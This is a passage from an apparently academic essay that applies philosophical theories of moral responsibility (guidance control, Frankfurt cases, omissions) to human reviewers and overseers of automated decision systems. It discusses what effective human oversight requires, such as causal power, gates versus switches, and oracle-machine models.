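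The problem matters for anyone judging a reviewer. Ana's process catches most errors if we describe it as "reviewing drafts", but none if we describe it as "reviewing drafts after three o'clock with a quota to meet". The narrower description seems fairer to a claimant whose file reached her at four, since the care she took in the morning didn't help him. But if we narrow the description until it fixes every detail of how she handled his file, including what she noticed, no process will ever seem responsive. A sensible description would include the conditions that affect how she reads, such as her workload and the time she has, and let the contents of the file vary.

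### Making the mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond to reasons and still not belong to the person who acts from it, for example if someone has secretly installed it in her brain. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that she has taken responsibility for it. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) describes this as an attitude towards processes of that kind, in which she sees herself as the agent of the behaviour they produce.

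In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt guidance control into conditions for systems that track human reasons and trace back to a responsible person. They also summarise what taking responsibility involves. The agent must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of those effects. She must also base both beliefs appropriately on her evidence. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) says that people typically acquire these beliefs gradually, through their moral education. They do not have to take responsibility afresh for each decision.

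Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the method is random and can't blame the coin for the result. A referee who decides to sign whatever the software drafts has also chosen a method and can't simply blame the software.

But this requirement seems to let people escape responsibility by refusing to accept it. Alfred Mele imagines a philosopher, Phil, who has concluded that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Phil still cares about other people's welfare and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Phil is not responsible, because he does not see his actions as an exercise of freedom. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where his boat goes.

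The comparison is not very convincing, because the sailor is right about his rudder, while we may think that Phil is wrong about himself. Andrew Eshleman, another critic, points out that we often blame people precisely because they fail to see themselves as the source of a harm. A referee who has convinced herself that her signature is a formality should not escape blame for that reason alone. Fischer has since said that, if he had to, he could drop the requirement that agents see themselves in a certain way and keep his main claims.

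### Whether one reaction shows a general capacity

Mele also challenges the idea that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. In his example, Fred is so afraid of going outside that he has not left his house in ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. He would leave if the house were on fire, because he fears fires even more. His mechanism therefore reacts to at least one reason, so Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that he is responsible for staying at home. Mele doubts that he is, assuming that Fred is not to blame for having the phobia.

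Fischer and Ravizza accept the implication, but they distinguish responsibility from blameworthiness. A responsible person is a suitable *candidate* for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, but it does not follow that anyone ought to resent that person. They call Fred responsible to distinguish him from a man with an irresistible urge, but they would not be inclined to blame him.

This reply explains why we might go easy on Fred, but it doesn't show that he was able to react to his daughter's wedding. A fire might move him only because it frightens him so much. If a referee who is terrified of her supervisor would refuse a bad draft only when signing it could send her to prison, that would be poor evidence that she could refuse a draft over a missing letter. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires "regular reasons-responsiveness", which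 is much stronger than what Fischer and Ravizza require. Fischer has said that he could also give up the claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason.

Todd and Tognazzini find a similar gap in receptivity. They imagine a man, Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see that yours is a reason not to slap you. He recognises plenty of reasons and reacts to some of them, so his mechanism appears to be moderately responsive. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

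Fischer and Ravizza might answer that Tony's pattern is too strange to count as understandable. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain matters.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. The first is that receptivity is also all of a piece, which would rule out blind spots, and they find that hard to believe. The second is that anyone who can recognise one reason of a certain type can recognise every reason of that type. This has some appeal, but Tony could still be blind to a whole type of reason, such as pain, and recognise all the others. They prefer the third, which adds a condition that the mechanism must be able to recognise the *actual* reason against what the agent did.

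The same condition would help in judging reviewers. Suppose a referee catches omitted letters and outdated rules, but nobody has taught her that a claimant without an interpreter may not have had a fair hearing. She is receptive to reasons in general and may score well on an audit, but she could not recognise the particular reason that mattered for the claimant in the fifth file. We might still blame her if she should have learned about interpreters, or blame the office for failing to train her.

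### Whether the ability to do otherwise comes back

We test a mechanism by asking what it would have done in other situations. Fischer argues that this doesn't bring back the alternatives he wanted to do without, because the other situations only help to describe a disposition of the mechanism that actually operated and don't have to be open to the agent. Similarly, we call a glass fragile because it would break if dropped, and it remains fragile when thick packaging means it can't break.

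In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) considers an objection from Brown, who is blamed for ignoring a reason and complains that he could not have acted on it. Fischer grants that this is so if determinism is true. He replies that the mechanism that produced Brown's choice had the general capacity to respond differently to that reason, and that this matters more than whether Brown had the power to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. He calls his approach "hybrid" because it relies on a general capacity but requires that capacity to belong to the mechanism that produced the action.

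McKenna and Paul Russell point out that if determinism is true, an agent who ignores a moral reason would ignore it again in exactly the same circumstances. We count her as reactive because she would have reacted to some *other* reason, and then we blame her for not reacting to this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether this irony is a good enough reason to reject the theory. It would be if blame required that she could have acted on that reason at that moment, but Fischer and his opponents disagree about whether it does.

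Susan Wolf takes a position between them. She thinks people deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons, even if their psychology made them unable to do anything else. A referee whose conscience makes her unable to sign a false ruling still deserves credit for refusing. But Wolf thinks it is unreasonable to blame someone whose psychology made her unable to do what reason required. On her view, guidance control is therefore enough for praise, but blame also requires regulative control.

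### Manipulated agents

The ownership condition is supposed to deal with manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza discuss with Bratman the example of Judith, who has always been peaceful. Without her knowledge, scientists implant in her a strong desire to be violent, and she hits a friend. The desire is not irresistible, since she would have held back if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear war. Bratman thinks she is to blame for giving in. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe and say she is not responsible, because she has not yet taken responsibility for the implanted mechanism.

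Derk Pereboom's "four-case argument" is harder to answer. In each case, a man called Plum commits a murder. In the first, neuroscientists control his decisions from moment to moment, though he still meets compatibilists' conditions for responsibility. In the second, they programmed him long before. In the third, his community indoctrinated him as a child, and in the fourth he had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that each case is relevantly like the one before it, so if Plum is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the last. The ownership condition does not help much, because the manipulators could also have given Plum the beliefs by which he takes responsibility.

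Fischer replies that Plum is responsible in all four cases but that the manipulation can keep him from being blameworthy. Pereboom rejects this distinction, since by "responsible" he means that Plum would deserve blame if he understood that what he did was wrong. If that is the right meaning, Fischer has conceded that manipulation can keep Plum from being responsible. On Fischer's view, guidance control makes someone eligible for blame, but whether she deserves it also depends on factors such as how she came by her values and how hard her motives were to resist. A referee who knowingly signs a bad ruling because her manager fires slow staff could therefore be responsible for signing it and still deserve little blame.

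## A reviewer whose refusal would change nothing

Guidance control, as described so far, concerns what a referee does, such as signing a bad ruling. A claimant who loses his benefit will usually blame her for the loss as well as for signing. It is harder to say whether he is right to blame her for the loss when her refusal would not have prevented it.

### Two offices

Eva reviews draft rulings on benefit appeals, and the software issues the ones she approves. One draft wrongly denies benefit to a man whose file contains a dismissal letter. Eva skims the file, misses the letter and approves the draft. She doesn't know that her manager approves every draft she refuses. He never saw this one, because she didn't refuse it.

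Fay does the same job in another office and misses the same kind of letter in the same careless way. Her screen has approve and refuse buttons, but neither is connected to anything. The software issues every ruling at six o'clock whatever she clicks, and she doesn't know this either.

Suppose both women could have found the letter by reading properly, and would have refused the draft if they had found it. We can ask whether each is responsible for approving the draft, for failing to prevent the denial, and for the outcome, the loss of the man's benefit.

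Both reviewers are responsible for approving. Each could have clicked "refuse", as could the referee with the hidden setting, so even a defender of the principle of alternate possibilities can blame her for approving. The other two questions are harder to answer.

### From the approval to the loss

In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) extend their account from actions to consequences, starting from two examples. In "Assassin", which retells the story of Jones and Black with new names, Sam shoots a mayor for his own reasons. His friend Jack has hidden a device in Sam's brain in case Sam wavers, but never has to use it. In "Missile", Joan knows that Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot keep it from hitting the city, but she deflects it to a less populous part.

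Sam could not have prevented the mayor's death, and Joan could not have prevented the bombing of Washington. Yet Sam seems responsible for the death, while Joan seems responsible only for which part of the city the missile hits. If so, Joan's inability to prevent the bombing cannot be what excuses her for it.

The philosopher Robert Heinaman proposed that a person is responsible for a state of affairs if she knowingly and intentionally does something that helps explain it. Fischer and Ravizza object that this would make Joan responsible for the bombing of Washington, since her deflecting the missile helps explain the bombing as much as Sam's shot helps explain the mayor's death.

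Their own test looks at the whole path from the agent's reasons to the consequence. Suppose that an action leads to a consequence through a certain type of process. The path is *responsive* if there is some other action that meets two conditions:

1. In some possible situation, the same type of mechanism operates in the agent, she has reason to perform the other action, and she performs it.
2. If she performed the other action, the same type of process followed, and no *triggering event* occurred that did not actually occur, the consequence would not happen.

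A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to the consequence. Jack never switched on the device, so we leave that triggering event out when we ask what would have happened if Sam had not fired, and the mayor lives. Elizabeth did launch the missile, so we keep her launch in, and the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does.

The same test separates the two reviewers. The manager's approval of Eva's draft is a triggering event that never occurred, so we leave it out. If Eva had then refused, the man would have kept his benefit, so she is responsible for his losing it. In Fay's office, the six o'clock release actually sent the denial, so we can't leave it out. The man loses his benefit whatever Fay clicks, so she is not responsible for his loss. She had even less influence than Joan, whose weapon at least moved the missile. A reviewer who could choose the legal ground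 for a denial but could not stop it would be more like Joan, and would be responsible for the ground.

Now suppose that Eva's manager approves the whole day's drafts in advance, and that a ruling needs only one approval. His approval has actually happened, so Eva may seem to have the same excuse as Fay. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a similar case, in which Charlie and Betty, unaware of each other, shoot the president at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If each could escape responsibility by pointing to the other, nobody would be even partly responsible for the death, which is very hard to believe. Fischer and Ravizza therefore suggest setting Betty's shot aside when judging Charlie, and Charlie's when judging Betty. Likewise, if Eva's approval and her manager's both send the ruling out, neither can use the other's approval as an excuse.

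The test is less clear about automatic backups. Suppose the software reissues any refused draft after an hour. We could call this a backup that never ran in the man's case, which would leave Eva responsible for his loss, or part of the office's ordinary process for issuing rulings, which would excuse her. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no exact account of what makes two processes the same type, or of what counts as starting a causal chain. They argue that this vagueness does no harm if it occurs only where our judgements are also unsure. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an office decide whether to blame Eva.

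### Van Inwagen's principle

Peter van Inwagen would reject the verdict that Eva is responsible for the man's loss. According to Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982), van Inwagen replaces the principle of alternate possibilities with two principles, one for particular events and one for states of affairs. In each case, a person is responsible only if she could have prevented the event or state of affairs. A state of affairs, in this sense, is a fact that could have come about in different ways.

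Van Inwagen also holds that a particular event could not have had different causes. A denial that the manager approved would therefore have been a different event from the one Eva approved. Eva could have prevented the denial she approved, and she may be responsible for it, but she is not responsible for the state of affairs in which the man loses his benefit, because she could not have prevented that.

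Van Inwagen's argument about states of affairs uses a version of Frankfurt's example in which Jones votes for Reagan, and a computer will make him do so if he leans towards Carter. It is therefore a fact that *either Jones votes for Reagan on his own or the computer makes him*. If Jones were responsible for this fact, van Inwagen asks, why would he not also be responsible for the fact that either he votes for Reagan on his own or 2 + 2 = 4? Nobody thinks he is responsible for the second fact. And if he is not responsible for the first, he is not responsible for the fact that he votes for Reagan, since he could only do so on his own or because the computer makes him.

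Fischer made two objections in 1982. First, he doubted that an event must have the causes it actually had. If the Emperor of Japan had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in different words, it would arguably have been the same attack. Second, he argued, as he later did against Naylor, that Jones has no real alternative if the computer would have taken over, because Jones could not have deliberately done otherwise.

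This second objection is a good objection to van Inwagen's treatment of Jones, but it doesn't apply to Eva. If she refuses, she does so for her own reasons, and the manager acts afterwards, so she deliberately controls whether the denial goes out on her approval. Neither objection answers the argument about states of affairs, which is the part that bears on the man's loss.

Fischer and Ravizza took up that argument in 1992. If we set the unused device aside and vary Sam's reasons, we can find situations in which he does not shoot the mayor, but none in which 2 + 2 is not 4. The two "either-or" facts therefore differ, and responsibility for one does not imply responsibility for the other.

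*Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will* (Fischer, 1998) adds an argument based on a case in which two assassins shoot a mayor at the same time. Neither could have prevented the mayor's death, so by van Inwagen's principle neither is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead. Fischer finds this implausible. He thinks that if both men are responsible when two bullets kill the mayor, Sam must be responsible when his bullet alone does.

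He suspects that van Inwagen's principle is tempting because we confuse the fact that the mayor dies with the fact that the mayor *had* to die, since Jack would have made Sam shoot him if Sam had wavered. Sam is responsible for the first but not for the second. Similarly, Eva can be responsible for the man losing his benefit without being responsible for the fact that he would have lost it anyway. Her manager is a better candidate for that second responsibility, since he chose to approve everything she refused.

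Fischer admits that he has no decisive argument. Van Inwagen can still say that each assassin is responsible for his own act of killing, and that this is enough responsibility. Both philosophers can blame Eva for sending out the denial, so they disagree more about how to describe what she did wrong than about whether she did wrong.

Van Inwagen defends his view again in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), starting from blame for results. If you promised to feed his cat and it starved, he would say its death is your fault. He argues that if something is a person's fault, there is something she should have done and didn't. If she should have done it, "do it" would have been the right advice had she asked. And that advice can't have been right if she was unable to follow it.

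This argument doesn't excuse Eva. If she had asked whether to approve or refuse the draft, she could have followed the advice to refuse it. But it would have been useless to tell her to protect the man's benefit by refusing the draft. So it may matter whether we blame her for what she did or for what she failed to prevent.

### Sharks in the water

The standard example of a failure to prevent harm appears in Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997). John sees a child struggling in the sea. He thinks he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered, and he walks on. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save the child.

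Matthew, by contrast, sees a child in the same trouble and dives in at once. If he had thought of walking on, an irresistible feeling of guilt would have made him dive in anyway. He deserves praise for the rescue, although he could not have done otherwise. The two cases suggest that people can be responsible for an act they could not have avoided, but can be responsible for *not* doing something only if they could have done it.

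Frankfurt objected that the comparison is unfair, because the obstacle is outside John but inside Matthew. Suppose there are no sharks, but an irresistible desire to do something else would have stopped John if he had begun to consider a rescue. He still could not have saved the child, but he now seems as responsible for his failure as Matthew is for his success.

Alison McIntyre makes the same point with a forest ranger who decides not to light a backfire that would stop a forest fire. In one version, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and his matches are wet. In another, his equipment works, but a neurologist would have intervened if the ranger had seriously considered using it. McIntyre holds only the second ranger responsible for failing to stop the fire, because he would have succeeded if he had tried. Randolph Clarke similarly proposes that a person is responsible for not doing something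 only if she would have done it had she intended to and tried.

Fischer abandons the asymmetry and applies the two-part test for consequences to omissions as well. John was responsive to reasons when he walked on, but the child would have drowned even if John had dived in, so he fails the second part. In Frankfurt's version he passes both parts, because the desire that would have stopped him played no role.

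McIntyre thinks this makes people responsible for too much. She imagines a guest who declines a dish of fried crickets without much thought. If he had looked at them closely, revulsion would have made him unable to decide to eat any. She finds it implausible that he is responsible for not eating them. Fischer replies that the revulsion played no part in the guest's decision, and that we should treat him as we treat John in Frankfurt's version. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who never considers refusing a draft is not excused by the panic she would have felt if she had considered it.

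Fay is like the ranger with wet matches, and on all these views she is not responsible for failing to prevent the man's loss. Eva's case is harder because the manager is outside her, like the sharks, but like the neurologist, he never had to act. She is not responsible for failing to prevent the loss under Clarke's condition, because the manager would have defeated her attempt, but she is responsible under Fischer's test, because we set the manager aside when we apply it.

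A case much like Eva's is part of the challenge in Swenson (2016), *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*. In "Penned-in Sharks", the sharks are in an enclosure, and someone would release them if John entered the water. Swenson argues in three steps:

1. John is not responsible for failing to save the child when the sharks are already in the water.
2. If he is not responsible then, he is not responsible when they are in the pen.
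3. If he is not responsible when they are in the pen, he is not responsible when only an irresistible urge would have stopped him.

If all three steps are right, Frankfurt was wrong about his own version of the case, and his verdict on Matthew is also in doubt. Clarke has to reject the third step, and Fischer has to reject the second, which is roughly the step from Fay to Eva. Anyone who blames Eva but not Fay for failing to prevent the loss must explain why it matters that Eva's office held its backup in reserve.

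Carolina Sartorio explains the difference between the two kinds of case in terms of causation. Her theory, which Graham (2018) examines in *Sartorio on Omissions and Responsibility for Outcomes*, compares two witnesses who don't bother to telephone the police. The witness's not trying causes the failure to call if the telephones work, but not if the lines are dead. This fits Fay, whose click had no effect on the ruling, and gives a clear answer about Eva's approval, which caused the denial. It is less clear whether Eva's *not refusing* caused the man's loss, since a refusal would only have brought in the manager.

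Philosophers are still divided. Sartorio (2017), in *The puzzle(s) of Frankfurt-style omission cases*, says that each solution to the problem creates new puzzles. *Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* (2021) argues against the asymmetry between actions and omissions without relying on a view of what omissions are. Capes and Swenson (2016) use omission cases to support the principle of alternate possibilities, and in particular a reply like Naylor's about whether the agent acts *on his own*.

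The answer matters little for a reviewer like Eva, because we can blame her for approving a denial that went out because she approved it. It matters more for a monitor, who watches a system that acts by itself and may have done nothing wrong except fail to stop it. If her stop button doesn't work, she is in John's position and is to blame at most for not trying. If it works but a colleague would have restarted the system at once, her case is like the disputed one in which John's sharks are penned in.

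### If the reviewer knows

Eva and Fay did not know that refusing was useless, but real reviewers may find out. For such cases, Fischer and Ravizza add the condition that a person is not responsible for a consequence if she brings it about *solely* because she believes she cannot prevent it.

Suppose Eva learns what her manager does with refused drafts. If she reads the man's file, finds the letter and approves the draft only because refusing seems pointless, then by this condition she is not responsible for his loss. She could still have refused, so she may be to blame for putting her name to a ruling she knew was wrong. If she keeps skimming because she wants to leave early, the manager's habit does not excuse her. An investigator may find it hard to tell the two cases apart, since in either one she could say the denial would have gone out anyway.

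### Four offices and a thousand decisions

We can use invented numbers to compare the effects of attention and a working veto. In each of four offices, software drafts 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. An attentive reviewer refuses 40 of the wrong drafts and mistakenly refuses 19 of the 950 right ones. An inattentive reviewer refuses none. A refusal reverses the decision in two of the offices and changes nothing in the other two.

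| Office | Drafts refused | Wrong decisions that stand | Right decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer, effective veto | 59 | 10 | 19 |
| Attentive reviewer, ineffective veto | 59 | 50 | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer, effective veto | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer, ineffective veto | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The reviewer's attention reduces wrong decisions only if her refusals take effect. If *d* is the share of wrong drafts that she refuses, and *v* is the share of those refusals that take effect, the number of wrong decisions that stand is 50 × (1 − *dv*). With *d* at 0.8 and *v* at 1, 10 wrong decisions stand. If only half of her refusals take effect, 30 stand. If either *d* or *v* is zero, all 50 stand.

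With the reviewer, the first office still makes 29 mistakes, counting the 10 wrong decisions she leaves in place and the 19 right ones she reverses. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, this is better than the 50 it would make without her. But if reversing a right decision does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, the office would do better without her.

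Blame follows a different pattern from harm. The attentive reviewer with an effective veto is responsible for the 19 decisions she wrongly reversed and the 10 errors she let through. But if she read those files with reasonable care, she deserves little or no blame.

The attentive reviewer with an ineffective veto refused 40 wrong drafts that stood anyway, and she is not to blame for them. If a manager overrode her, he is responsible for those decisions. If nobody connected her button, the blame belongs to whoever should have connected it, or to whoever knew and did nothing about it.

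Everyone in the dispute about Jones can agree that the inattentive reviewer with an effective veto is the easiest to blame. She approved all 50 wrong decisions, and with ordinary care she could have stopped about 40 of them.

How much we can blame the inattentive reviewer with an *ineffective* veto depends on why it is ineffective. If she is like Eva, her approvals sent out all 50 wrong decisions, and Fischer and Ravizza would hold her responsible for the results. Under van Inwagen's principle, she would be responsible only for her own part in them. If she is like Fay, she is to blame for careless approvals that had no effect. In either case, the office may also be to blame, because it set up the process so that a better reviewer would not have helped the claimants.

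### Feeling responsible

Overseers also form their own views about what they are responsible for. In an experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026), 274 people recruited online watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen listed six actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

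In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among the remaining actions. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with only one selectable action felt significantly less responsible for the crash than people in each of the other groups. They also gave lower ratings when asked whether they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four or six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups.

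Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as people keep a meaningful choice. But in the last round no action could have saved the drone, so a participant with six actions had no more power to prevent the crash than a participant with one. The ratings therefore seem to have followed the choice people thought they had rather than their power to intervene.

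How responsible someone feels for an outcome is thus poor evidence of how responsible she is. Fay would probably feel terrible on hearing that the man had lost his benefit, then feel better on hearing that her buttons did nothing, even though what she had done was the same. An overseer can also feel less responsible than she is. Someone given a single option can still reject it, and if she carelessly accepts it when rejecting it would have prevented harm, feeling that she had no choice does not excuse her.

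The experiment also doesn't show that people who feel responsible oversee better. The group that felt least responsible made the most accurate decisions in the first nine rounds, but that was because the system let them select only the right answer. The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might react differently.

Feelings may still matter for motivation, since a reviewer who thinks the result depends on her has a reason to read the file. This gives designers a reason to offer pseudo-options, which only seem to give her influence. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-options, but their last round suggests that they would work, since people felt responsible for a crash that none of their options could have prevented.

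## The power to intervene as a condition of effective oversight

The main reason for thinking that oversight requires the power to intervene is that, in the four offices described earlier, even an attentive reviewer prevented wrong decisions only where her refusals took effect. A button that does nothing may encourage a reviewer to read the file, but it cannot protect the claimant. Regulators also want reviewers to have this power. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision".

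### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues defend a detailed version of this position. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can act on the system or its effects in a way that makes a relevant difference.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
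- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

An overseer who fails one condition may meet the others. Someone who monitors self-driving cars may have a working stop button and know when to press it, but lack self-control because the job is so dull that she can't keep her mind on it. A racist who oversees university admissions may have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

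How much power an overseer needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions tutor may only need to be able to disregard the software's ranking and report the fault. Overseers also need enough time to use their power. If a stop button works only for a split second, nobody can press it in time.

Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive. Someone who halts a production line for fun has made a real difference, even if it was foolish to do so. By the same reasoning, a referee who must write a report each time she overrides the software still has the power to override it. They warn that such a rule may discourage her from overriding the software, but they count this as a threat to her intentions rather than to her power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies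 the four conditions to screen design, also stresses that overseers need lasting motivation as well as information and controls.

### Responsibility plus fitting intentions

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They include fitting intentions because a saboteur can be fully responsible for what she does.

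In a footnote, they explain that by self-control they mean Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. They add causal power as a separate condition, so guidance control alone is not enough to make someone an effective overseer. Fay had guidance control when she clicked "approve", but her buttons were disconnected, so she could not have protected anyone.

The formula fits less well with Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. Eva carelessly approved a denial that her manager would have approved anyway, and Fischer and Ravizza would hold her responsible for the man's loss. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to be able to make a relevant difference, but Eva could not have changed whether he lost his benefit. Their formal definition is looser and requires only the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. Eva's approval did cause the denial,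 so she might satisfy the definition but not the explanation that accompanies it.

Their definition of self-control also requires more than guidance control, because an agent must be able to decide on *any* course of action in her situation. Jones could not have decided to spare Smith, because Black would have intervened, yet Fischer and Ravizza think Jones had guidance control.

An overseer needs the power to change outcomes, not only responsiveness to reasons. If she could not decide to press the stop button no matter what she saw, she would be useless as a safeguard. This requirement therefore best fits the sense of "responsible" in which a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers on her beach. It concerns whom we can rely on to prevent harm, which is a separate question from whom we may blame afterwards.

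### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies an overseer's power by what would happen if she did nothing. A person is *constitutive* of a decision process if no decision can take effect without her contribution. She is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by itself but she could prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch, and they use the distinction to define human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop.

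One computer acts only if a person approves its suggestion, while another acts unless she vetoes it within a limited time. She might see almost the same screen in both cases, but if she leaves her desk, the first computer waits and the second goes ahead.

A person who monitors a system carefully and rightly leaves it alone has no effect on what it does. Baum and Laux think she still contributes, because she would have prevented a faulty decision if the system had made one. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and who can substantially reduce risks by doing so. They infer that oversight is always corrective. A reviewer who approves every decision by routine is not an overseer, even if no decision can take effect without her approval.

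This seems right about Dot, who missed every fault in her five files and signed them all. But the need for her signature doesn't disqualify her, since Ana's office needs a signature too, and Ana finds the faults and refuses the bad drafts. A monitor who spends her shift looking at her phone oversees nothing, even though she is in a corrective position. Ana differs from the other two because she is prepared and pays attention.

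Baum and Laux can still count Ana as an overseer, because they allow one person to have both roles. The software drafts rulings without her, so her role in drafting is corrective. The office can't issue them without her, so her role in issuing is constitutive. They admit that the classification depends on where we draw the boundaries of the process. For example, a driver might have to confirm each lane change, while the car chooses its own route unless she objects.

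They worry that if the roles are combined, someone who keeps a process moving may lose the distance she needs to criticise it. They suggest having an independent person look for patterns across many decisions, or designing the software to show a reviewer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

A gate has one advantage over a switch. If the reviewer at a gate falls ill, no wrong ruling goes out, whereas a system with a switch keeps running if its monitor falls asleep. This is an advantage only where acting is more dangerous than waiting. Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent may suffer as much from never getting a ruling as from getting a wrong one.

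Being a gate does not guarantee power over the outcome either. Suppose every draft stays on Eva's screen until she clicks to approve or refuse it. No ruling can go out without her click, so she is constitutive. But her manager approves whatever she refuses, so the ruling is the same either way.

### People as oracles

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) provide a way to describe Eva's position exactly. They borrow the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, which is a computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. If the question is *w*, the oracle returns *f*(*w*), and the machine can use this answer without any information about how *f* works. In their model a person supplies the answers, which may be mistaken or inconsistent.

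A question is a *real query* if the answer affects which outputs the machine can produce. Eva's choice between "approve" and "refuse" is not a real query, because both answers lead to the denial. A person may also answer with an emergency stop, which ends the process without any output, but Chiodo and colleagues exclude this option when they decide whether a query is real.

They distinguish three arrangements and illustrate them with a route planner in a car:

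- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries. The planner offers the driver one route, and she can take it or ignore it.
- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks one real query at the end, and the answer is the output. The planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one.
- In *involved interaction*, the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says she wants to visit her brother. The planner asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and who is coming, and each answer affects what it asks next. It may end up suggesting the train.

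In mathematical terms, a system under trivial monitoring computes a function that does not depend on the person. Endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the machine converts its problem into a single query to the person and outputs the answer. Involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the machine can make repeated queries and compute between them. A Turing reduction can solve more problems with the same oracle (here, the person), which is one reason Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction.

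They also point out that a choice can be too large for a person to use. Twenty yes-or-no questions distinguish 2²⁰ combinations of answers, or just over a million. A driver can answer twenty questions but can't choose from a list of a million routes. The person also learns something about what the machine is doing from questions asked along the way. But a long series of questions can be tiring, and many small answers may make little difference to the result.

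"Trivial monitoring" is a misleading name if we care about preventing harm. When a robot is about to crush someone's hand, the power to stop it is what matters. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. Their classification measures how much a person influences the machine's answer, so by itself it doesn't show how well that person could protect anyone.

They also discuss a bank that receives credit scores from another company. The bank is free to judge each application for itself, but if it simply lends to everyone above a certain score, they think it has slipped back from endpoint action to trivial monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, by which a query is real if different answers *could* lead to different outputs. A bank that always follows the score could still have decided otherwise, so it has the power to change the outcome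 even though it responds to nothing about the applicant except the score.

### Power that belongs to a team

One objection to making power a condition is that an overseer without power may still do useful work if she can alert someone who has it. Gaube and colleagues describe such an arrangement in radiology. A radiologist corrects the AI's report on a single patient. If she keeps seeing the same mistake, she can report it to people who monitor the system's performance over time, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. Other staff check that the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual duties.

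This arrangement gives the power to intervene to someone else, but oversight still depends on that power. Sterz and colleagues can accept the arrangement, since their definition allows several people to be responsible for the same risk. But the radiologist's report protects patients only if somebody reads it, takes it seriously and acts in time. If each of these steps succeeds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of her reports will lead to timely action.

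Chiodo and colleagues describe how such a chain failed during the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019. An automatic detector sent the message "fire", without an exact location, to an employee on his third day in the job. Under the cathedral's procedure, he had to phone a guard, who had to make the six-minute or so climb to the attic and look. The guard went to the attic of the wrong building. The employee called his manager, who did not answer at first. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than half an hour after the first alarm.

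Overseers may also leave a problem to each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that when two people both had formal oversight duties, neither might take responsibility. They recommend defining each person's role more clearly.

Sharing becomes harder still with AI agents, which carry out long series of actions and may pass work to other agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action in such a series. Where the work crosses organisations, whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents should keep the oversight coherent. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez points out that stopping agents at one point may leave the activity running somewhere else.

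### Capability, feasibility and degrees of power

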